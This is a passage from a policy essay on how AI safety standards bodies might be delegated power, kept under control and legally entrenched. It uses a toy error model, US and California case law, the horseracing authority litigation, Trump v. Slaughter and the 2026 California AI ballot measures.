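A fixed rule gets worse with age. Suppose the right threshold moves every year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. If the statute stays at 10, its average squared error is 9 after one year, 18 after two and 36 after four. A board that revises the threshold every year keeps that error at 4 or 2.25. Even the company board, which has a bias of 4 points, does better than the statute from the second year on, though it does worse in the first.

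Supporters of SB 813 made the same argument without calculations. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told legislators that technical requirements in a statute could become obsolete before anyone implements them, according to the Assembly committee. Sen. McNerney's office quoted him as arguing that outside experts could adapt to new technology more nimbly than the legislature.

This argument assumes that the board learns faster than the legislature. A new kind of model might make last year's test data useless, and then the board's error would grow along with the uncertainty. A board that meets four times a year and has no laboratory may not learn much faster than a legislative committee.

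There is some evidence that legislatures behave roughly as the model predicts. Epstein and O'Halloran studied 257 major American laws passed after the Second World War. Congress tended to give the executive less discretion when the other party held the White House, and more on technical subjects. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan measured the detail of statutes by their length. They found that American states wrote more detailed laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, when the legislature and governor were politically opposed and the legislature had the capacity to write such laws. Both studies describe what politicians do, which may differ from what would serve the public.

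### What the model leaves out

In the model, a threshold that is 3 points too strict is exactly as bad as one that is 3 points too lenient. This is surely wrong for biological weapons, since excessive strictness delays a product while excessive leniency could contribute to an epidemic. If leniency is worse, the loss from the company board's bias is more than 4, and a fixed rule should be stricter than the average of 10.

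The model leaves out predictability too. A developer may spend a year building safeguards to meet a 10-point threshold, and a board that changes it every year could waste that work. The model also assumes that the legislature wants the right threshold, although legislators have their own donors and local employers to consider.

Nobody has measured s, b or e for an AI standard, and the numbers here are invented. The model is useful for showing what someone arguing for delegation has to establish. For example, someone who wants a company-dominated board to have wide discretion has to believe that its bias is smaller than the mistakes everyone else would make.

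The most serious omission is the possibility that the board's bias depends on how much discretion it has. Suppose each extra point on the threshold saves a developer $5 million in safeguards. If the statute lets the board choose between 9 and 11 points, moving it from the strictest choice to the loosest is worth $10 million to the developer. If the board can choose anything from 5 to 40, that move is worth $175 million. The developer then has a reason to spend far more on nominations, research grants and jobs for former members, and a board that started with a bias of 2 points might become more biased.

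### Drift, uneven treatment and blame

Broad discretion also lets a board make a large change in small steps. If it raised the threshold from 10 points by 2 points each year, the threshold would reach 20 in five years. Each step might have a decent technical reason, but the legislature might have rejected the whole change if anyone had proposed it at once.

A board with a loose mandate can also treat similar developers differently. Suppose two models each give novices a 12-point advantage. The board passes one because its developer sells it to medical researchers, and fails the other because anyone can use it. SB 813's draft would have allowed this, since its list included both purpose and affected populations. The distinction may be sensible, because researchers are easier to supervise than the public, but an outsider would struggle to tell it from a favour to a well-connected company.

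Legislators may also like broad mandates because they can take credit for a law that promises safe AI and blame the board when the standard turns out too strict or too weak. Voters can't remove the board's members, and legislators can truthfully say that they didn't set the standard.

### Ways to control discretion

A legislature can keep much of the benefit of delegation by setting limits within which the board may choose. A statutory minimum level of safety would put an upper limit on the threshold in the biological test. Suppose the right threshold is equally likely to be 7 or 13, which keeps the average at 10 and the standard deviation at 3. The company board, with a bias of 2, would choose 9 or 15. If the statute forbids anything above 13, the board would choose 9 or 13, and its average squared error would fall from 4 to 2. The same limit would help the independent board less. If that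 board always missed by exactly 1.5 points, its average squared error would fall from 2.25 to about 1.7.

But the legislature has to choose the limit well. If it forbade anything above 10, the company board would choose 9 or 10, and its cost would rise to 6.5. A limit that was right when the law passed may become this bad as models change, so a wide range is safer than a narrow one when the legislature can't revise the limit often.

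Publishing the board's reasons helps with drift and uneven treatment. If the board has to explain why a 12-point advantage was acceptable for the medical model, the developer of the failed model can check whether the same reasons apply to its own model. SB 813's June draft would have made the commission publish each standard, the law it related to and the date of its latest revision, but not the reasons for the standard. However, a board would have to keep some of its reasons for a biological standard secret.

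Notice and comment requires a board to publish a draft, invite anyone to respond, and answer the main objections before it adopts a final version. This gives people without seats a chance to find mistakes, but it takes time. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the federal workplace-safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard, though comment periods were only one of several causes. Delay can cancel the advantage of delegation. If the right threshold moves as fast as in the earlier example, an unbiased board that needs two years to adopt its estimate has an average cost of 20.25 on the day the standard takes effect. A legislature that reset the number to its best guess every year would have a cost of 9 a year after each reset.

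The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 813 did not specify which procedure the commission had to follow. The Chamber could not tell whether the state's Administrative Procedure Act applied, with its rules on public comment, evidence and court review. Nor could it tell whether the standards would be advice, unofficial benchmarks or conditions for complying with other laws. The Assembly committee's staff suggested tying adoption of the standards to the Act's process, but the amended text they printed did not do so.

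The Chamber's complaint about legal status was stronger than its complaint about procedure. California's Act already covers any general rule that a state agency enforces, unless the legislature expressly exempts it. If the state had suspended an auditor for ignoring the commission's standards, a court would probably have asked whether the commission had adopted them as regulations. Purely voluntary advice would probably not have needed that process. But the same standard could be advice to a developer, a condition of an auditor's registration and evidence in a lawsuit, and the draft did not separate these uses.

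Courts can cancel a standard that goes beyond the statute or has no reasonable explanation. In 1983, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had acted arbitrarily when it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. But judges need something to compare the standard with. They can easily see that a 12-point threshold breaks a statute that sets the threshold at 10 points, but they will hesitate to say that 12 points is not "appropriate" if the statute asks only for that. Court review is therefore weakest when a board has the most discretion. It also tends to favour developers, since a company that fails a test has an obvious injury to sue over, while a citizen worried about a lenient test may not.

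Deadlines work better when missing one has a consequence. California's law specifies no consequence if the agency misses its 2028 deadline for verifier criteria. In 1984, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates, and banned the burial of any waste that still had no standard after the last date. An AI law could similarly put a 10-point threshold into effect if the board adopts nothing within a year. Companies with enough votes to block a decision would then gain less from blocking it.

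The legislature can also override a board by passing another law, but this is hard to do. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court barred Congress from cancelling executive decisions without sending the measure to the president. A 1996 law gives Congress a faster procedure for rejecting agency rules, but the president can still veto the rejection, and Congress rejected only one rule this way in the law's first 20 years.

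For the biological test, a sensible combination might be a statutory range of 5 to 15 points, a default of 10, written reasons for every change and a comment period of about a month. The board could then respond to new models fairly quickly, and a company would gain much less from controlling it than if the board had an instruction without these constraints.

### How much Congress can leave to an agency

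The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine limits how much of it Congress can hand over. Since *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), Congress has had to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

This test has been easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. One of them, *Schechter Poultry*, is relevant to AI because the law at issue let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for the president to approve, with almost no guidance on what the codes should achieve. In 2001, by contrast, all nine justices upheld a law telling an agency to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

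*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) continued this approach. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telephone companies to subsidise services for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Six justices held that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, because the FCC could not raise less or more than the programmes needed. The three dissenters wanted a stricter test.

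Courts would therefore probably uphold a federal law that required an agency to keep AI risk "appropriate" in light of SB 813's list. They would be less likely to uphold an instruction simply to "ensure safety," particularly if the agency could use it to stop the release of any model. In the air-quality case, the Court noted that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's power affects the whole economy. California's delegations fall under state law, and its courts mainly ask whether the legislature made the basic policy choice and provided safeguards against abuse.

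### Private rule-makers and the horseracing cases

Courts are much stricter when a private body makes the rules. A 1935 law let coal producers responsible for more than two-thirds of output agree with a majority of miners on working hours, and the agreement then bound every other producer. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people setting the rules could have interests opposed to those of the businesses that had to obey them. In 1937 Congress passed a new law that let local coal boards only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld it in 1940.

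The best modern test of how much discretion a board should have is the dispute over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit corporation. In 2020, Congress gave it power to write and enforce national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the policy, as Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) recounts in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*.

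The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the arrangement down in 2022. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules. Congress modeled this power on the law that governs FINRA, the brokerage regulator. Courts have upheld FINRA because the Securities and Exchange Commission has the final say on its proposed rules and its enforcement, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court lets thoroughbred racing authority continue to oversee tracks*.

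The amendment settled the rule-making question in the Fifth Circuit, but not the enforcement question. In 2024 the court held that the Authority still had too much power to investigate and punish people. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court set aside that decision and two rulings in the Authority's favour, and told the lower courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. SCOTUSblog's *Oklahoma v. United States* records the order in one of the three cases.

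*Consumers' Research* had also involved a private company, which runs the telephone fund and estimates how much money it needs. The Court approved the arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's directors and makes the final decision on its estimates. The Authority saw the ruling as support for its own position. Its opponents answered that the FTC cannot appoint or remove the Authority's directors, and that the telephone case did not concern enforcement powers, according to The Racing Biz's *Supreme Court sends HISA cases back to lower courts*.

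The lower courts then disagreed again. In December 2025, three judges of the Sixth Circuit unanimously upheld the law because the Authority "lacks the final say" over both rules and enforcement, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Authority's rule-making power but struck down its enforcement power for a second time. Duncan objected that the Authority could issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek injunctions "without the FTC's say-so". The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, which the Sixth Circuit considers enough oversight and the Fifth Circuit does not.

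| Private body | Who had the final say on rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coal producers and miners, 1935 law | The private groups | Struck down in 1936 |
| Local coal boards, 1937 law | A federal commission | Upheld in 1940 |
| Horseracing Authority, 2020 law | The Authority, if its rule fitted the statute | Struck down by the Fifth Circuit in 2022 |
| Horseracing Authority, as amended in 2022 | The FTC | Rule-making upheld by both circuits; they disagree on enforcement |
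| Telephone fund administrator | The FCC | Upheld in 2025 |

On May 15, 2026, Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's *Certificate of Compliance* (2026) shows that the Authority's lawyers dated their response August 28, when the petition was still pending. The Eighth Circuit had not issued its new decision by late June. The law was still in effect then, although an injunction limited enforcement in Louisiana, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*.

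### Making a private AI body's future standards binding

Suppose Congress barred developers from releasing any frontier model that doesn't meet the current standards of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If the authority later cut its threshold from 10 points to 5, every developer would have to comply, including Meta and Cohere, whose leaders have opposed or criticised the plan, even though no official had approved the change. This arrangement is close to the one in *Carter Coal*, and both the Fifth and the Sixth Circuits would probably reject it. Nobody can challenge the planned authority on this ground now, because no law requires anyone to follow its standards.

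Congress could avoid much of the problem by adopting one dated edition of the standards. It would then be choosing an existing text, as American governments do when they adopt a particular edition of a building or electrical code. Similarly, a federal regulation that refers to a private document covers only the approved edition. But an edition from early 2027 would go out of date almost as quickly as a number written into the statute. Illinois's SB 315 instead refers auditors to generally accepted standards without naming a text. A court could read that as a reference to what competent auditors do, so no single private body would control its meaning.

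If Congress wanted future editions to bind as well, it would need a federal agency with power to reject or rewrite each one. It would also have to tell the agency what the standards are for, or the law could run into the same problem as the trade associations' codes in 1935. For the law to be safe in the Fifth Circuit, the agency would have to control investigations and penalties from the start. The private authority could test a model and report that it had failed, but a public official would decide whether to block its release.

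A legal power of review may mean little in practice. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* points out that the horseracing Authority's rules stay binding until the FTC chooses to change them. An AI agency would need staff who could judge a biological test, and CAISI's small budget would not pay for many. The FTC has 60 days to decide on a horseracing rule, and even that would be slow for an authority that revised its tests every quarter. The agency could avoid this delay by approving a range, say 5 to 15 points, and letting the authority move within it. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI.

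Oversight at least gives regulated companies somewhere to complain. In September 2026, Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, asked the FTC to review the horseracing Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls (Tupikova, 2026, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*). If a private AI authority had no supervisor, an unhappy developer would have to persuade the authority itself or sue.

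Letting the government choose the authority's directors would make the body look more subordinate, as in the telephone case. But the Supreme Court held in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995) that a corporation is part of the government, for purposes of constitutional rights, if the government creates it by special law to pursue public goals and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit used that test to decide that the horseracing Authority is private, so the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers do not apply to its directors. Cato argues that the rules should apply to anyone with significant federal power, whatever the body's legal form. If the Supreme Court agreed, the president, a department head or a court would have to choose the directors of a private AI authority with binding powers, so companies could not elect them.

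Who sits on the private board could matter in court too. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the horseracing law unfairly put people in charge of their competitors. The trial judge had found no proof that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. Employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a much more obvious financial interest when voting on a standard for Cohere. Even if an agency approved the rules, Cohere could argue that the process denied it a fair decision-maker. A state version of the board would also need active supervision to keep its protection from antitrust law.

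## Legal ways to make a standards body hard to change or abolish

Entrenchment, the legal protection of a body against change or abolition, varies in strength. An official can close some bodies by signing a memo, but closing others would take a statewide vote.

### What a law can lock

A law can protect some parts of a standards body from change but not others. It might protect the body's existence, the formula for its seats, its powers, its budget or its standards.

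Suppose a state constitution guarantees an AI commission with seven members but leaves its budget to the legislature. The legislature couldn't abolish the commission, but it could cut the budget until the commission had no staff to run the biological-weapons test. If the constitution guaranteed the money but let the governor replace members at will, a new governor could replace all seven and change how the commission votes. If the constitution contained the 10-point threshold, even raising it to 12 points would need the voters' consent.

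| Legal basis | Example | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive decision | CAISI, the federal AI testing centre | The president or a department head | A signature |
| Ordinary federal statute | CAISI, if Congress passes a bill on it | Congress and the president | A majority in each chamber (usually 60 of 100 senators in practice) and a signature, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto |
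| Statute with protected terms or funding | The Federal Reserve | Congress and the president | The same votes, but the president can't remove members over policy |
| Voter-approved California statute | California Privacy Protection Agency | The voters, and the legislature as far as the measure allows | A majority of voters, or whatever vote the measure sets |
| California constitution | California Public Utilities Commission | The voters | A majority of voters, after a petition or two-thirds of each house puts the question on the ballot |

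### Bodies created by executive decision

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk notes that its mission statement changed too. Congress didn't vote on either change, because it had never formally authorised the institute, as FedScoop reported. The administration renamed it again in 2026, also without needing a vote.

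The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board ended with the change of president. Biden had ordered the department to set it up, and in April 2024 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members. Thirteen were company chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The others included civil rights leaders, academics, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and it helped the department write a voluntary framework published in November 2024.

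On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the acting secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. The board had lasted about nine months. Having members who ran some of the most valuable companies in the world gave the board no legal protection.

The executive order that Governor Newsom promised for December 2026 would be just as easy to undo. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw it on his first day.

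### Putting CAISI into a statute

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give CAISI a basis in law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the centre would get up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, could charge fees to large developers and auditors, and would license the auditors.

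*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the 269-page draft was split into 11 bills because it covered so many subjects that it could have gone to eight House committees. The bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363, offers much less than the draft did. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises $20 million a year, gives the director no power to regulate and ends the centre five years after the bill becomes law.

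The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Even the $100 million would only have been authorised, and Congress would still have had to appropriate it.

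If H.R. 9363 became law, no president could legally abolish or rename the centre without Congress. But several of CAISI's recent troubles could happen again. The committee's text gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. It also lets the director decide whether to publish evaluations, so another halt in publication would be legal.

The sunset clause also removes one of the main advantages of a statute. An ordinary law lasts until both chambers agree to repeal it, so the body it creates survives if Congress does nothing. Under H.R. 9363, the centre would end after five years unless both chambers passed a new law to keep it.

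A determined administration can also dismantle a body that a statute protects. Congress had recognised the US Agency for International Development in a 1998 law and had not voted to abolish it, but in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, dismissed most of its staff and moved what remained into the State Department.

None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December, but any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

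The rules for AI developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

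Even an ordinary federal statute can protect a body well, because a majority that wants to abolish the body faces the same filibuster and veto thresholds as the majority that created it. Democrats won both chambers in November and will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. To create an AI agency over a filibuster, they would still need four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

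### Protected terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress could also limit the president's power to remove a board's members. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt removed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission over a policy disagreement, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died the next year, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit on removal, reasoning that the FTC acted more like a legislature or a court than like part of the executive.

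Congress gave dozens of later boards similar protection. Combined with staggered terms, this protection slows a president's efforts to change a board's membership. If a seven-member AI board had seven-year terms and one seat came open each year, a new president would need four years to appoint a majority.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the law required. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions without cause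 too.

The Court did not fully define executive power, but it held that an agency uses such power when it issues binding rules for private parties, decides cases about them or sues them on behalf of the United States. A federal AI board that could fine developers or block a model's release would surely be using executive power, so Congress probably can't protect its members from removal. A board that only published voluntary tests would have less power but a better argument for protection.

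On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI board has no such tradition. Roberts accepted that some offices involve no executive power, but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, and did not include agencies such as the one that handles workplace discrimination.

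Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. She also warned that the decision would cause chaos because lower courts would have to work out which officials it covers. One open question is whether the president can directly remove an official appointed by a department head. The answer would matter if Congress let the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director and limited the grounds for dismissal.

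The ruling may also make it hard for Congress to take power back from a board. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a law that reduced his new control over the agencies, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. If Congress gives an AI board broad powers because it trusts the current president, it may be unable to take them back when the next president controls the board.

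The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules as ways to limit a president's control. Suppose the seven-member AI board needs five votes to adopt a standard, and four of its members are from the president's party. The president would need the support of at least one opposition member to loosen the biological threshold. But if he dismissed all three opposition members, the remaining four could not adopt any standards.

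These rules can help a president who wants to stop the board from working, even though they restrain one who wants it to act. The National Labor Relations Board, which needs three members to decide cases, lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. A default threshold in the statute would reduce this problem and make a blocking vote less useful to companies.

*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it doesn't stop a state from protecting its own board members. California's constitution would have governed the for-cause rule in the January draft of SB 813.

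### Protected money

Congress can also give a body income that doesn't depend on yearly appropriations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set by law. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

The arrangement protected the bureau from Congress's yearly budget disputes but not from a hostile director or a new law. In February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. In July Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Guaranteed income helps only if the people in charge want to spend it, so it offers less protection when the president can replace them at will.

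### Statutes that voters approve

California's legislature usually can't change a law that voters adopted by ballot initiative unless voters approve the change. An initiative can waive this rule, and its drafters choose what vote the legislature then needs, from a simple majority to a much larger one. Proposition 22, which app-based transport companies sponsored in 2020 to keep their drivers classified as contractors, requires a seven-eighths vote in each house.

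California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in November 2020 by passing Proposition 24, with about 56% in favour. The legislature can amend the measure by a simple majority, with the governor's signature, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting consumers' privacy. It can therefore strengthen the agency about as easily as it can pass any other bill, but would almost certainly need voters' approval to abolish it.

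Courts enforce the limits that a ballot measure sets on how legislators can amend it. California's Proposition 103, a 1988 measure on insurance prices, let the legislature amend it by a two-thirds vote if the change furthered the measure's purposes. The legislature later exempted one type of insurance from the price rules. In *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption because it did not further those purposes, even though the bill had received the required votes.

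Proposition 24 also guarantees the privacy agency $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, but it doesn't protect the five board members from dismissal. The governor appoints two of them, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Whoever appointed a member can dismiss them at any time.

The agency's recent work on AI suggests this gap may matter. In 2025 it narrowed its draft rules on automated decision-making after businesses, legislators and Governor Newsom criticised them. The board may have found the criticism convincing, but its members also knew that some of the critics could replace them, and the protection that Proposition 24 gives the agency did not prevent them from doing so.

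### The AI measures filed for California's 2026 ballot

Between October and December 2025, campaigners and companies filed five AI measures for California's November 2026 ballot. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* lists all five as statutes, each needing 546,651 signatures to qualify. Three would have created new bodies. The other two, from OpenAI and from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, dealt mainly with chatbots and children.

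| Measure | New body | How the legislature could amend it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commission | Independent commission of seven | Two-thirds of each house to further its purposes; voters must approve any weakening | Withdrawn February 26, 2026 |
| Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission | Commission of seven in the state Department of Justice | Not reported | Withdrawn February 26, 2026 |
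| Charitable Research Oversight Board | Independent board in the same department | Not reported | Not confirmed |
| OpenAI's chatbot measure | None | Two-thirds of the legislature and the governor's signature | Replaced by a joint measure in January 2026 |
| Common Sense Media's children's safety measure | None | A majority of the legislature and the governor's signature | Replaced by the same joint measure |

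Alexander Oldham filed the first two measures. The AI Safety Commission would have come closest to an entrenched AI regulator. It could have fined developers, certified their safety plans and delayed some expansions of their models' capabilities. Under the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), two-thirds of each house could have strengthened the law, but any amendment "reducing Commission authority", narrowing the law's coverage or weakening its enforcement would have needed the voters' approval.

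For example, one test for whether the commission would regulate a company was a valuation above $10 billion. The legislature could have lowered this threshold to $5 billion by a two-thirds vote. To raise it to $20 billion because small companies had grown in value, the legislature would have had to wait for an election.

Oldham made the commission hard to change or abolish but left its technical standards flexible. The commission had to review its definition of a frontier system at least once a year. Four of the seven commissioners could start an emergency review, and any emergency change would lapse after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal process. A mistake in the definition would therefore have been much easier to fix than a mistake in the commission's design.

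The measure also protected the commission's members and funding. The governor would have appointed three commissioners, the attorney general two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker one each, so no official would have chosen a majority. Commissioners would have served staggered six-year terms and could have been removed only for cause. One permitted cause was "bias favoring regulated entities", which is vague enough that an official might have used it against a commissioner who merely found a company's argument persuasive. The text did not specify who could remove a commissioner.

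Companies would have paid an annual fee of up to 0.5% of their Californian revenue, capped at $20 million. Four companies with $4 billion each in Californian revenue could therefore have contributed $80 million a year. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars annually and that the fees would cover most of this. The legislature would have had little opportunity to cut the commission's funding, but the commission's income would have fallen if developers had left the state.

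Oldham could begin collecting signatures on February 5, 2026, but withdrew the measure three weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. On the same day, he withdrew his other measure, which covered only AI developers set up as non-profits or public benefit corporations (companies with a stated public purpose). Its commission could have set standards for how those developers pursue that purpose, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*.

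Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI before his death in 2024, proposed the Charitable Research Oversight Board jointly with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The board would have had the power to reverse a research organisation's conversion from a non-profit into a business, including conversions since January 2024. That would probably have covered OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

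OpenAI's measure would have entrenched rules instead of a standards body. Among other things, developers would have had to tell users under 18 that a companion chatbot is an AI and keep a protocol for conversations about suicide. OpenAI's measure would have required a two-thirds vote for amendments, while Common Sense's would have required a simple majority. In California's 40-seat Senate, a simple majority is 21 votes, so 20 senators can block an amendment. A two-thirds vote is 27, so 14 senators can block one. If the rules turned out to be too weak, OpenAI would have had to win over six fewer senators to keep them under the two-thirds rule.

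Both chatbot measures also contained a clause that would have cancelled other AI safety measures on the same ballot that received fewer votes. The AI Safety Commission could therefore have won a majority and still failed if a chatbot measure had received more votes.

### Constitutional protection and its limits

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to replace their rival California ballot proposals with a joint measure. It is unconfirmed whether the joint measure would have amended the state constitution. An initiative needs about 875,000 signatures to propose a constitutional amendment, compared with 546,651 for a statute, but either passes with a simple majority of votes. The legislature can't change a constitutional amendment without voter approval, however large its majority, unless the amendment allows it.

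A constitution can also protect some features of a body and leave others to ordinary law. California's constitution establishes the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity and gas companies, and gives its five members staggered six-year terms. The governor appoints them with the Senate's approval but can't dismiss them. Only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. The constitution also lets the legislature give the commission further powers by ordinary statute. The legislature could let an AI commission built this way regulate new risks without a statewide vote, but could not abolish it. In 2004, voters also added California's stem cell agency to the constitution.

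None of these protections would stop Congress from overriding a state body's powers, because federal law takes precedence over state constitutions as well as state statutes. Oldham's measure included a clause meant to limit this, under which only an express federal ban or a direct conflict could displace the measure. The clause would have had little effect, because the reach of federal law is a question of federal law.

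The threat to state bodies depends heavily on how Congress words the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A California AI commission could then keep its seats, budget and place in the constitution but be unable to require a developer to pass the biological test. Trahan's November 19 outline would instead let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

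## Whether an AI standards body should be entrenched

Anyone deciding whether to entrench a standards body has to guess whether it is more likely that a good body will be abolished or that a faulty one will survive, and how much harm each would do.

### Why governments might tie their own hands

A government that relaxes a safety rule gets the benefits before any harm appears. Suppose a developer's new model gives novices a 12-point advantage in the biological-weapons test, where the limit is 10, and the company threatens to build its next data centre abroad unless it can release the model. A waiver would bring jobs before the next election, but if the model later helped someone cause an epidemic, another government might be in office.

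Public attention also fades faster than lobbying does. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion, as Silicon Valley Bank and others had asked. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $210 billion in assets. Its managers had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, so the law was at most one cause. The episode also shows a limit to the argument for entrenchment, because the Federal Reserve, which has more legal protection than almost any other federal regulator, used its discretion under the 2018 law to loosen the rules for banks of that size.

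Supporters add that a secure body can plan ahead. A good test engineer who could earn more at an AI company has little reason to join an office that may close next year. A secure body can also build a laboratory and keep its results comparable over time.

### The time-inconsistency argument

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the theoretical case for binding a government in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They studied policies that a government has good reason to announce but also to abandon once people have acted on the announcement. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People build there anyway, because they foresee that the government will want to protect the houses once they are built.

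The same could happen with the biological test. Suppose adequate safeguards cost $300 million and a developer has to plan them before training begins. If the developer believes the government will enforce the 10-point limit, it pays for them. If it expects a waiver, it skips them and finishes with a model that scores 14 points and is worth $10 billion. The government must then either block a valuable product or grant the waiver, and it may well grant it. The government would have done better if the developer had believed from the start that the limit would be enforced.

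Giving the decision to a body that politicians can't overrule solves this problem only if that body would refuse the waiver. A board on which AI companies hold most votes would probably grant it, and entrenching that board would make the problem worse.

### What central banks can and can't show

Governments have tested this argument most thoroughly in controlling inflation. A government can create a brief boom by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Once people expect the faster rise, they demand higher wages, and the boom ends but the inflation remains. Many countries have therefore let a central bank set interest rates and stopped ministers from dismissing its governors over policy.

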